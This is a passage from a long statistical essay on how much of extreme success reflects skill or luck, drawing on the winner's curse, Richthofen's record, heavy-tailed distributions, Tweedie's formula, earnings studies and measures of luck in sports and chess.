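Selection also makes a winner's result misleading if it is taken at face value. This problem is called the *winner's curse*, a name that comes from auctions. When several oil companies bid for the same drilling rights, each relies on its own estimate of how much oil there is. Even if these estimates are accurate on average, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the most, so the winning estimate is usually too high.

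The same happens in the amateur golf league. Luck averages zero for a golfer picked at random, so that golfer's raw score is right on average, but the winner's is not. The table shows, in rounded figures, what to expect of the leader after one round.

| Players in the league | Winner's margin over the average | Part due to skill | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 strokes | 4.5 | 8.0 |
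| 1,000 | 16.2 strokes | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 strokes | 6.9 | 12.3 |

A winner's score overstates their skill by more in a larger league. But Kelley's formula from the previous section, which multiplies the margin by the reliability of 0.36, gives the correct average in every row without using the number of players.

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to a puzzle about selection. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate of a golfer's skill depends only on the prior and her score, so it makes no difference whether we chose her before the round or because she won it. Yet in classical statistics the highest of many scores is biased upwards, and the bias grows with the number of competitors. It seems that one of the two approaches must be wrong about whether to correct for selection.

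The usual reply, which the medical statistician Stephen Senn has developed, is that using a prior already corrects for this selection. If a golfer beats the average by 19 strokes, the result is much more surprising when she is the only golfer we are watching than when she is the best of 10,000. But in both cases the margin takes some mixture of great skill and great luck, and the most probable mixture is the same. Watching more golfers makes us more likely to see such a score, but it doesn't change what usually causes one.

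This answer depends on the prior being right, and selection makes errors in the prior matter more. Suppose someone believes the league's reliability is 0.5 when it is really 0.36. For a golfer 5 strokes better than average, the mistake adds 0.7 strokes to the estimate of her skill, which hardly matters. For the best of 10,000, it adds 2.7 strokes. Someone who uses no prior and keeps the raw score doesn't correct for the winner's curse at all. Classical corrections for selection are therefore a sensible precaution for people who don't trust their prior, but they shouldn't add one to an estimate they have already shrunk correctly.

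Dawid's result also requires that whoever made the selection used only the data we have. Efron and Morris chose Roberto Clemente for their baseball sample because he was an exceptional hitter, so the choice was evidence of his ability in addition to his first 45 turns at bat. Likewise, if a scout with a good record recommends a young player, the recommendation should raise our estimate of the player's ability even after we have seen the player's statistics, provided the scout noticed something the statistics leave out.

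### Richthofen's 80 victories

Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", shot down more aircraft than any other pilot of the First World War. *Theory of Aces: Fame by chance or merit?*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, counted the web pages that mentioned each of 392 German aces, meaning pilots with at least five victories. Richthofen had 27% of the pages, though he shot down only 1.6% of the aircraft the aces brought down. Ten extra victories roughly doubled a pilot's expected number of pages. Anyone who judges fighter pilots by the famous ones is therefore using a sample strongly skewed toward pilots with many victories.

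In *Theory of aces: high score by skill or luck?*, Simkin and Roychowdhury then asked whether the scores came from skill. If every fight were an even contest, the chance of winning 80 in a row would be about one in $10^{24}$, and Richthofen would have to be a prodigy. But German pilots did not fight on even terms. The 2,894 pilots on the German lists were credited with 6,759 victories, and only 810 of them were killed in action, died of their wounds or were captured. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted those 810 cases as defeats because the official German rules credited a pilot with a victory only if his opponent met about the same fate.

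They suggest several reasons for the imbalance. The Germans fought mostly over their own side of the front, where a German pilot with a damaged aircraft could land safely but an Allied pilot who came down went to a prison camp. Many Allied pilots flew less well-armed aircraft. Some German victories were probably doubtful, since historians have found cases where German pilots got credit for three Allied aircraft when the Allies had lost only one or two. The Germans may also have been better pilots. None of this should matter much for comparing German pilots with one another.

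If we count only fights that ended in a victory or a defeat, the average German pilot lost 10.7% of them. At that rate, a pilot's chance of winning 80 in a row is about one in 8,500. Among 2,894 pilots, the chance that at least one wins 80 in a row is 29%. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that Richthofen's score was "within the reach of chance".

That figure assumes all pilots were equally good, but the records show they were not. Pilots lost about 25% of their first recorded fights and 7% of their fifth, and after about ten fights the rate settled near 3%. If pilots had been identical and never changed, the loss rate would have stayed at 10.7%. Either pilots improved with experience, or the weaker ones died early.

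Early deaths could produce the whole drop without anyone improving. If half the pilots lose 40% of their fights and the other half lose 3%, the average defeat rate is 21.5% in the first fight. By the sixth, most of the weak pilots are gone and the average is 6%, and by the eleventh it is 3.3%. Simkin and Roychowdhury reasoned in this way, but with a full range of defeat rates instead of two. They looked for the distribution of rates that best explained how many pilots had lost, and how many had stopped undefeated, after each number of victories. They used a principle called maximum entropy to favour smoother distributions.

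They then used this distribution as a prior and updated it on each pilot's own record. Richthofen won 80 times and then died in action. His most probable defeat rate was 2.5%, which would place him only in about the top 27% of German fighter pilots.

The study's 29% figure assumes that every pilot fought until he lost, but roughly 2,100 of the 2,894 never lost. Many joined shortly before the end of the war, and over 800 never scored a victory and were never wounded or shot down. Since few pilots had the chance to fight 80 times, 29% is too high for a group of identical pilots with the average defeat rate. The published counts allow a calculation without this assumption. The 178 pilots who reached ten victories went on to score 1,872 more, so about 91% of victories from the tenth onwards were followed by another. The rest were final victories, whatever the reason the pilot stopped scoring.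 If all 178 had shared that 91% chance, at least one of them would have reached 80 about 27% of the time. So among pilots who already had ten victories, Richthofen's score would not be surprising even if they were all equally good.

Simkin and Roychowdhury also assume that pilots don't learn, though they admit that both learning and differences in ability played a part and that their data cannot separate the two. They argue that allowing for learning would make the differences in innate ability smaller, and Richthofen even less exceptional. That may well be true of his innate ability. But a pilot who gains skill in his first twenty fights still has it in his next twenty, so it counts as skill in the sense used here. An estimate of how dangerous Richthofen was in 1918 should include what he had learned since 1916.

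The model also measures only how often a pilot lost, not how quickly he won. A pilot who shot down 20 aircraft in two months gets the same estimate as one who took two years, if neither lost. Finding opponents and getting into position to attack them was a large part of the job, and pilots who did it well could have won more often as a result. Some of the difference must also have come from opportunity, since a pilot on a quiet part of the front met fewer opponents. The study can't show how much of Richthofen's lead came from either.

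We can learn little from the data about the very best pilots, even about how well they avoided defeat. A pilot who loses 2.5% of his fights has about a 0.33% chance of matching Richthofen's record of 80 wins followed by a loss, and so does a pilot who loses only 0.5%. A loss rate of 1.5% fits the record slightly better than either. The estimate of 2.5% comes from combining Richthofen's record with the prior, so it depends on how many extremely good pilots the prior allows for.

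There are too few other top pilots to show whether Richthofen was nearly unbeatable. Only 34 men reached 30 victories. In their next 315 recorded fights, 11 of them were defeated, a loss rate of 3.5% per fight, which is no better than the rate for pilots with between ten and thirty victories. If a large share of the 34 had been nearly unbeatable, the rate should have been clearly lower. But if three of them lost one fight in 200 and the others lost 3.5%, the combined rate would be about 3.2%, and eleven defeats are far too few to distinguish that from 3.5%. Richthofen could have been one of a few such pilots, or an ordinary member of the top quarter who kept fighting and surviving.

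## Are the people with the most extreme results the most skilled?

Richthofen shot down more aircraft than any other pilot of the First World War, yet by Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate, several hundred German pilots were better than him at avoiding defeat. Such mismatches between ability and results are common. Gregory Lewis points out in *Why the tails come apart* that the players with the fastest recorded tennis serves were not the best players of their time, and that thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but do not play in the NBA. Height and a fast serve both help, but the tallest people and the fastest servers seldom get the best results.

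Lewis's explanation uses a scatter plot in which each dot is a competitor, with skill on the horizontal axis and results on the vertical axis. If skill and results are correlated, the dots form a cloud shaped like a tilted ellipse. The dot furthest to the right is the most skilled competitor, and the highest dot is the most successful. Because the end of the ellipse is rounded, these are usually different dots unless the correlation is nearly perfect or there are few competitors.

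He adds a toy example in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in that trait, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3 above. Adding the two traits gives these people totals of 5.5 and 6, so the richest person probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though extra intelligence never reduces wealth in this example.

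The geometry also gives the size of the gap. Measured in standard deviations, a person's expected result is their skill multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, someone whose skill is 4 standard deviations above average (about one person in 30,000) should expect a result only 2 above (about one in 44). The same holds in reverse for someone with a result 4 above. (Lewis writes R-squared, the square of the correlation, but the rule needs the correlation itself.)

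In the golf league from the previous sections, the correlation between skill and performance in a single round is 0.6, the square root of the reliability. The winner among 10,000 players beats the average by about 19 strokes, and about 7 of those strokes come from skill. But the most skilled player should be nearly 12 strokes better than average, and about a hundred players have skill more than 7 strokes better than average. So the winner is probably not the best golfer, or even one of the best fifty. The winner is still the right person to back in the next round, because nobody else has a higher expected skill.

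### Is extreme success mostly luck?

Joachim Klement argues in the CFA Institute essay *Extremely Successful?* that luck matters more as success becomes more extreme, and that extremely successful people succeed "almost entirely due to luck".

When skill and luck are both normally distributed, luck's expected share of a player's margin over the average is the same for any margin. In the golf league, that share is 64%, whether the margin is 5 strokes or 20. On average, a bigger margin means more luck, but also more skill in the same proportion.

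Klement simulated 10,000 investors. He gave each a skill score and a luck score, both spread evenly between 0 and 100 rather than normally distributed. Performance was 95% skill and 5% luck. Only half of the top 1% of performers were in the top 1% for skill, and only one in ten of the top 0.1% were in the top 0.1% for skill. When he changed the weights to 55% skill and 45% luck, one in seven of the top 1% of performers were in the top 1% for skill, and none of the top 0.1% were in the top 0.1% for skill.

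His model should produce roughly these figures, but they don't support his conclusion. With the 95% weight, the top 0.1% of performers have an average skill of about 99.7 out of 100, but they fail his test because it requires a score above 99.9. Skill accounts for about 96% of their lead over the average investor. With the 55% weight, their average skill is still about 98.7, and luck accounts for about 45% of their lead, which is the weight he gave it.

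The simulation does show that luck largely decides the order among people of nearly equal skill. Klement also warns that people who copy the most successful investors will probably be following less skilled ones. That is true compared with the most skilled investors, but nobody can identify them from the results. With the 55% weight, the top 1% of performers have an average skill of about 95.7, so anyone choosing by results should still choose from the top 0.1%.

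### Heavy tails

Many real outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than they would be if scores were evenly spread or followed a bell curve. Under a bell curve, or normal distribution, fewer than one in a hundred people who are more than 4 standard deviations above average are also more than 5 above. Under a *power law*, also called a Pareto distribution, the share of people above a given value who have at least twice that value is the same however large the value is. If a quarter of the people with at least a million dollars have at least two million, then a quarter of those have at least four million.

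Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* gives two examples of heavy-tailed results. The top 0.5% of the companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, account for more than two-thirds of the companies' total market value. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median bestselling author. Daniel and Todd advise against sorting quantities into heavy-tailed and not heavy-tailed, because heaviness is a matter of degree.

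An extreme total usually has many causes if the quantities being summed are thin-tailed, but a single big cause if they are heavy-tailed. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) explains this distinction, which Nair, Wierman and Zwart draw in their textbook on heavy tails. If a random group of people has a very high average height, probably most of them are tall. If it has a very high average number of Twitter followers, probably one member has an enormous following and the rest have ordinary ones.

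Cunningham applies this to Bob Beamon's long jump of 8.90 metres at the 1968 Olympics, which the economist Scott Sumner had attributed to a coincidence of several favourable factors. Cunningham argues that the jump was so far beyond usual results that one big cause is more likely. The thin air of Mexico City and a following wind cannot fully explain the jump, since Beamon's rivals had the same conditions and did not jump nearly as far. Even if Cunningham is right, that one big cause could have been skill or luck.

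### When better results mean less skill

If luck has a sufficiently heavier tail than skill, expected skill first rises and then falls as results become more extreme. Suppose that in one round in 100, someone badly miscounts a golfer's card, and luck then has a standard deviation of 20 strokes instead of 4. (A miscount is luck because it would not recur.)

| Strokes better than average | Expected skill without miscounts | Expected skill with miscounts | Probability that the card is miscounted |
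|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2% |
| 15 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 15% |
| 20 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 25 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 99.7% |

A 15-stroke lead is good evidence that a player is strong, but a lead of 25 strokes mainly suggests a miscount. In a league of 10,000, about eleven players would record leads of 25 strokes or more, and they would be barely better than average. Yet the miscounts lower the reliability only from 0.36 to 0.31. Someone who knew only the reliability and applied Kelley's formula would credit a player with a 25-stroke lead with 7.8 strokes of skill, about thirteen times the correct figure.

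Cunningham gives everyday examples of this pattern. A lower price makes a purchase better value until the price is so low that the buyer gets suspicious. Each admiring detail in a biography makes its subject more impressive until the reader begins to doubt the biographer. A company that tests a change to its website may be convinced by a 2% improvement, but a 50% improvement probably means that someone set up the test wrongly. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already shown in 1961 that someone who reasons by Bayes' rule will discount outliers if the errors are heavy-tailed.

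*Tweedie's formula*, which Cunningham uses, gives expected skill exactly when luck is normal and independent of skill. Let $x$ be a person's result, $\sigma^2$ the variance of luck, and $f(x)$ the density of results, meaning how common results near $x$ are in the field. Then

$$E[\text{skill} \mid x] = x + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log f(x)$$

where $E[\text{skill} \mid x]$ is the average skill of people with result $x$. The last term is the correction for luck. It is large and negative where results quickly become rarer as $x$ rises, because many people with slightly worse results could have reached $x$ by luck. We don't need to know how skill is distributed, since the spread of results already contains the necessary information. In the original golf league, the slope of $\log f$ is $-x/25$ and the variance of luck is 16, so the formula gives $x - 16x/25$, or $0.36x$, which is Kelley's formula.

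Suppose instead that the density of results is proportional to $1/x^3$ when the margin $x$ is large. The slope is then $-3/x$, and the correction reduces a golfer's 48-stroke lead by only one stroke. This happens when luck is normal and skill is heavy-tailed. Extreme results then come almost entirely from skill, so the usual advice to shrink them heavily is wrong.

The formula also shows that when luck is normally distributed, expected skill can't fall as results improve. Its rate of increase equals the variance of skill among people with result $x$ divided by the variance of luck, and variances can't be negative. Cunningham lists a falling case among the possibilities, but it would require luck with a different distribution.

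If skill is normally distributed and luck has the heavy tail, the same formula applies with the two swapped. When skill has a variance of 9, expected skill far out in the tail is $27/x$, or about half a stroke for the golfer who leads by 48. So the same spread of results and the same lead can mean either 47 strokes of skill or half a stroke, depending on which part has the heavy tail.

### How heavy must the tail be?

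If skill is normally distributed and luck follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail, expected skill levels off above the group average as scores rise. Cunningham's claim that expected skill eventually falls whenever skill has the thinner tail is therefore too broad.

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, prove when it falls all the way back. They were studying what happens when someone optimises hard for an imperfect measure of a goal, but the theorem covers any sum of two independent quantities. In the terms used here, it has two main conditions. Luck must be *subexponential*, which roughly means that its tail is heavier than any exponential one, so that when two independent pieces of luck have a huge total, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. The tail of skill must also be lighter by more than a linear factor,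 meaning that the chance of luck above $t$, divided by the chance of skill above $t$, grows faster than $t$ itself. If skill also has a finite average, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[\text{skill} \mid \text{skill} + \text{luck} \geq t] = E[\text{skill}]$$

In other words, as the bar for success rises, the people who clear it become, on average, no more skilled than the whole group.

The proof divides people above the bar according to their skill. Those with ordinary skill needed enormous luck. The tail of the luck distribution is so flat at that level that a little extra skill barely improves anyone's chance of clearing the bar, so the mix of skill in this group is almost the same as in the general population. Others clear the bar with enormous skill, or with fairly large amounts of both skill and luck, but under the theorem's conditions they become too rare, compared with people who had enormous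 luck alone, to affect the average skill.

Kwa and Thomas also prove a converse. If skill has no upper limit and the tail of luck falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, the expected skill of the people above the bar grows without limit as the bar rises, whatever the tail of skill looks like.

If skill and luck are independent, people chosen for extreme results are on average at least as skilled as people chosen at random, even when luck has the heavy tail. So a billionaire's fortune might not be evidence of ability, but it could not be evidence of below-average ability.

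### Survivors

Heavy-tailed luck can also make long survival a worse sign of skill than shorter survival. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm's skill was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its performance was its skill plus a luck term that stayed fixed for the firm's life. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%.

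When luck was normally distributed, the proportion of skilled firms among the survivors kept rising. When Denrell and colleagues drew luck from a very heavy-tailed distribution instead, the proportion rose at first but then fell back towards 50%, the proportion among new firms. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. The researchers also proved that, in a simpler version without new firms, the proportion returns to its starting value exactly when luck is *long-tailed*. This means that someone whose luck is known to exceed a very high level will almost certainly exceed it by any fixed further amount too. People with one extra unit of skill are then hardly more likely than others to reach a very high level of performance.

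When luck was redrawn in every period, the proportion of skilled firms always rose, even with the same heavy-tailed distribution of luck. A firm that survives 100 periods with fresh luck has passed 100 separate tests, and the early ones, which have a low bar, are informative about skill. If luck is fixed, the firm has in effect passed a single test with a very high bar. The investor who held one company's shares for ten winning years was in a similar position to the firm with fixed luck.

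A fixed luck term counts as luck here if the same people would not have it in another firm, even though it recurs every year and so may sound more like skill. A restaurant that happens to open where the city later builds a railway station will do well for decades, but its owner's next restaurant probably won't.

### Bold competitors

The theorem's weakest assumption is that luck is independent of skill. In many fields competitors choose how much risk to take, and less skilled ones may take more. Suppose half the competitors are careful and half are gamblers. The careful competitors' results average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the gamblers' results average 0, with a standard deviation of 2. Among results above 1, careful competitors outnumber gamblers by about three to two. Above 5, there are nearly 200 gamblers for every careful competitor.

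The luck in each group is normally distributed and averages zero, so this reversal can occur without heavy tails. Here the people with the best results are less skilled on average than people chosen at random, which can't happen when skill and luck are independent. Kwa and Thomas give their own example of this.

*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March. In this model, when enough firms compete for first place, the firm with the most variable performance is likely to win, whatever its average. Weak firms therefore have a reason to take excessive risks, because that is their only chance of winning.

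Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, tested a similar idea on professional forecasters, using quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal. According to Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events (six) had the worst overall accuracy, missing the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that because extreme outcomes are rare, forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while those who overreact to one signal often do. Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who foresaw a rise in inflation, credited a visit to a maker of $250 jeans who could not keep up with demand. In the two preceding periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55.

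The result is less surprising than it sounds, because anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will have more extreme hits and also more large errors. It shows why counting hits without counting misses is a mistake. Average error may be the wrong measure for someone who mainly needs warning of a crash and would accept several false alarms for one correct call, but that person should still ask how many false alarms there were.

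### The second best

In 2012 Denrell and Liu argued more generally that the highest performers may be less skilled, on average, than those just below them. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes their two models. In one, competitors go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. When this effect is strong, the competitors with the most successes have lower average skill than those with somewhat fewer. Extremely skilled people are rare and gain little from the effect because they would succeed nearly every time anyway, while people of moderate skill are far more numerous and can gain a lot. Denrell's intuition is that an extreme result indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics more than exceptional skill.

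The other model adds random noise to performance and produces a similar pattern when there is enough noise. However, Tweedie's formula rules out this pattern if the noise is normally distributed, independent of skill and added to it. For the pattern to appear, the noise has to be heavy-tailed, larger for some competitors than others, or unequal in its effects in some other way. A large amount of luck in a field is therefore not a sufficient reason to prefer the second best.

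Liu and Tsay report evidence from 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts with a Top 20 single reached only about 40th to 45th place, on average, with their next one. Acts whose single peaked between 22nd and 30th had the highest predicted position for their next one. Liu and Tsay suggest that record companies should try to sign these acts rather than those in the Top 20. They mention the Korean singer PSY, whose video for "Gangnam Style" spread much further than expected and owed much of its success to early luck that led to more success.

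Checking a result against the same act's next attempt is the right kind of test, but a musician's next single is an imperfect measure of skill. After a big hit, a record company may promote the follow-up more or less heavily, and listeners may have tired of the style. The dip can also appear below the top. In an exploratory survey of academics, Liu and Tsay found that among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, those with more citations sometimes got fewer votes for impact. They explain this with a model in which the negative relationship appears in the middle of the range.

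### Are the best-paid people the cleverest?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, looked for a similar pattern in pay. They used Swedish records to compare 59,000 men's scores on a compulsory cognitive test for military service with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The men took the test at 18 or 19, according to Fortune (2023).

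Higher earners had higher ability scores over most of the income range. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. The top 1% earned about twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University's summary of the study (2023). Keuschnigg and colleagues found a weaker plateau for occupational prestige. They think family resources and early luck, which later success multiplies, explain who reaches the very top.

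The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the study covers only men in Sweden and measures only their cognitive ability, which is just one part of skill. If the highest-paid men are better at negotiating or leading people, they could score no higher on a cognitive test than men who earn half as much and still be more skilled at their jobs.

A more serious problem is that the plateau did not appear in similar data from Finland. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used Finnish military tests and earnings at the same ages, with complete records for 336,000 men. The Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same up to about the 90th percentile of earnings. Above that, the Swedish curve flattens and the Finnish one gets steeper. In Finland, 29% of the top 1% of earners were in the highest of the nine score bands, the largest share at any level of pay. In Sweden,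 the share in the highest band fell steeply above the 97th percentile.

The Finnish military also tested recruits for personality traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead. Average scores on this test also rose more and more steeply towards the top of the pay scale. So in Finland, at least, both kinds of ability still mattered among the best paid.

Terviö could not explain the difference between the countries. Finnish men took the test during service and Swedish men before it, so perhaps more of Sweden's future high earners didn't try on the test. The countries may also differ in how much of their income top earners can record as capital income instead of wages. Finland's data were less precise for very high wages, but that would tend to hide a steep rise at the top rather than create one.

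Terviö then worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on Finland and Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. Cowen (2024) quotes their abstract in *IQ matters more at the very top*, on his blog Marginal Revolution. They found that the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher on average than median earners. In both countries the relationship between scores and earnings was steepest at the top, and almost no top earners had the lowest scores. The Swedish plateau therefore looks like an exception, at least in the Nordic countries. But in all these results the average top earner is only about one standard deviation above the middle, and about one man in six scores higher than that. As Lewis's ellipse would lead us to expect, the highest earners are clever as a group but mostly not the cleverest people.

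### How heavy are real tails?

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested the common assumption that individual performance is normally distributed. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that a Pareto distribution describes performance better. Their largest study counted how many articles 490,185 researchers had published in the top five journals of their field over nine and a half years. The Pareto curve fitted better in all 54 fields. The average misfit was about 24,000 for the Pareto curve and 44 trillion for the normal curve.

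That comparison shows that the normal curve fits these counts very badly, but it doesn't show that the Pareto curve fits them well, because O'Boyle and Aguinis tried only those two. They also included only researchers with at least one article in a top journal, which leaves out everyone who tried and failed to publish in one. *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2014) replied that such extreme departures from normality may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* (Marritt) explains one of their main points, which concerns samples taken only from the upper tail of a normal curve. If we keep only people more than 2 standard deviations above average, half of them lie within 0.3 standard deviations of the cut-off and a few lie far beyond it. This sample looks skewed, with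 a few stars, even though skill in the whole population follows a normal curve.

The blog mathbabe (2015) objects that O'Boyle and Aguinis switch between definitions of performance and so apply findings about professional athletes to ordinary workers. This seems a fair criticism of their advice that managers concentrate on elite workers. It does not affect the narrower finding that publication counts and similar measures have far more extreme values than a normal curve would produce.

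Even that finding doesn't show whether skill or luck has the heavy tail. A researcher with 40 top articles might be far more able than one with ten, or might have had one early success that brought money, assistants and well-known co-authors. A single set of counts can't distinguish these explanations, but later results from the same people under new conditions can help. If skill has the heavy tail, people who are far ahead in one period should usually stay far ahead in the next. If luck does, they should often fall behind people whose first results were merely good, as the acts with Top 20 singles did.

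## How much of winning in sports and games is chance?

Sport is a good place to measure luck because the same competitors meet repeatedly under the same rules, and leagues publish every result. How much of winning is chance depends heavily on who is playing and on whether the measure is a single game or a whole season.

### Subtracting luck from a league table

If a coin toss decided every game in a league, some teams would still finish with better records than others. Over $N$ games, a team's share of wins would have a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.055 for an 82-game season in the NBA (basketball) and 0.121 for a 17-game season in the NFL (American football). If real records vary more than this, the extra variation must come from something that lasts through the season, chiefly skill.

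Variances of independent quantities add up, so the spread of skill can be found by subtraction:

$$\text{variance of skill} = \text{variance of win shares} - \frac{0.25}{N}$$

In the 2024–25 NBA season, team wins ranged from 17 (Utah) to 68 (Oklahoma City). The share of games each team won had a standard deviation of 0.163, or a variance of 0.0265. If coin tosses had decided every game, the expected variance would have been 0.0030. That leaves 0.0235 for skill, so luck accounts for about 11% of the variance, and the season's reliability, the share of variance due to skill, is 0.89. The table gives the same calculation for the NFL and Major League Baseball (MLB).

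| League and season | Games per team | Standard deviation of win shares | If every game were a coin toss | Standard deviation of skill | Luck's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, 2024–25 | 82 | 0.163 | 0.055 | 0.153 | 11% |
| MLB, 2024 | 162 | 0.077 | 0.039 | 0.066 | 26% |
| NFL, 2024 | 17 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.181 | 31% |

We can apply Kelley's formula directly to these figures. Oklahoma City's 68 wins suggest a team good enough to win about 65 games in an average season. Detroit's 15 wins in 17 NFL games suggest a team good enough to win about 13.

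The method is crude. A coin toss slightly overstates the luck in uneven contests, because the result of a game that one side wins 80% of the time varies less than a coin toss. Correcting for this raises the NFL's reliability from 0.69 to 0.73. Luck that lasts all season is a bigger problem. If a team loses its best player to injury in the first week, the method counts the resulting losses as a lack of skill. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, also object that the method doesn't adjust win shares for the strength of opponents, so a team that happened to face strong ones looks weaker than it is.

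One season also contains few teams, so a single team can change the result considerably. Without the Chicago White Sox, who lost 121 games in 2024, luck's share in baseball that year would be 40% instead of 26%. It is therefore better to average several seasons, as Mauboussin, who popularised the method, did. He put luck's share at 53% in ice hockey, 38% in American football, 34% in baseball, 31% in English Premier League football and 12% in basketball. He arranges activities on a line from pure luck to pure skill, with roulette and slot machines beyond hockey at the luck end, and chess and running races beyond basketball at the skill end. To place other activities quickly, he suggests asking whether a player can lose on purpose, which is possible in chess but not in roulette.

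### One game or a whole season

Mauboussin's figures are for whole seasons, and a long season can make up for very random games. In the table, luck's share is about the same in baseball as in American football, but baseball teams play nearly ten times as many games. With skill spread as it was in 2024, reliability reaches one half after about 57 games in baseball, 8 in American football and 11 in basketball.

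Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, used betting odds instead of results to measure the luck in single games. Before one baseball game, the bookmaker's prices implied a 55.9% chance of winning for the Chicago Cubs and 46.1% for the Arizona Diamondbacks. These add up to 102% because the bookmaker keeps a margin, and dividing both by 1.02 gives 54.8% and 45.2%. Lopez and colleagues checked that teams won about as often as such adjusted odds implied. They then used about ten seasons of odds to estimate each team's strength each week, and calculated how likely the stronger of two randomly drawn teams was to win on neutral ground.

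The better team's median probability of winning was 67% in the NBA, 64% in the NFL, 57% in the National Hockey League (NHL) and 56% in baseball. A baseball team playing at home against an equal opponent wins 54% of the time, so playing at home helps almost as much as being the better team. Lopez and colleagues also simulated knockout tournaments and found that baseball's playoffs would need 16 teams and a series of about 75 games in every round to favour strong teams as much as the NBA's do.

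Lopez and colleagues found basketball games slightly more predictable than American football games, but the subtraction for 2024 and estimates by Gilbert and Wells suggest the reverse. Gilbert and Wells modelled each team's performance as varying from game to game around a fixed level of skill. Over the 2015 to 2017 seasons, they estimated that luck made up 62% to 75% of the variance in a single NFL performance and 68% to 76% in the NBA. The difference is within the margins of error. By all three methods, single games of hockey and baseball are much closer to coin tosses.

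Even when a season's standings are reliable, the best team often doesn't finish first. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the strongest team finishes with the best record 45% of the time in the NBA and 30% to 32% of the time in the other three leagues. The strongest team usually has several rivals nearly as good, and a few lucky wins can put one of them ahead.

### Is there luck in chess?

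Gilbert and Wells count unpredictable variation in a player's own performance as luck, so a game can involve luck even without dice or hidden cards. They give the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which a beginner often beats an experienced player. By their measure, luck made up 64% of the variance in single performances among leading players of chess, which many people regard as a game of pure skill. The figure was 59% among professional players of the board game Go and 99.8% among players of the card game *Race for the Galaxy*.

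Arpad Elo built the same idea into the rating system that chess players use. *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2015) describes his model. Each player has an average strength, and the strength they show in a game varies around it with a standard deviation of 200 rating points. Whoever shows more strength in the game wins. A player whose average is 200 points higher than their opponent's should therefore score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

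Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, tried to separate two reasons why weaker players win. Sometimes the players are nearly equal. But a game can also contain an element of pure chance, which would let a hopeless player beat a perfect one occasionally. Their model supposes that with probability $\alpha$ a coin toss decides the match, and otherwise the players' skill decides it in the usual way:

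$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in skill, scaled to be 1 for a typical pair of competitors. Jerdee and Newman call $\beta$ the depth of competition. It is the number of skill levels between a typical pair, where one level is the difference that lets the better player win 73% of the time if $\alpha$ is zero.

They fitted the model to six sports and games. The depth was 0.68 for tournament Scrabble, 1.01 for the NBA, 1.17 for online chess, 1.44 for men's professional tennis, 1.73 for men's international football and 1.77 for a fighting video game. In most cases they found little evidence that $\alpha$ was above zero, but they couldn't rule it out, because a game with a lot of pure chance and a game between nearly equal players produce very similar results.

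Football may have come out deeper than chess because international football includes matches between the best national teams and some very weak ones, while online chess sites usually pair people of similar strength. Jerdee and Newman stress that depth depends on who is competing as well as on the game itself, and that a tournament restricted to international masters would have few levels even though chess as a whole has many.

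### Poker and fantasy sports

In many countries the law treats games of skill more leniently than games of chance, so courts have asked which of the two predominates in poker. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, proposed a way to decide. Suppose that with probability $\pi$ skill determines who comes out ahead, and otherwise a coin toss does. The better player then finishes ahead with probability $\pi + (1-\pi)/2$, so skill predominates ($\pi > 1/2$) exactly when that probability exceeds 75%.

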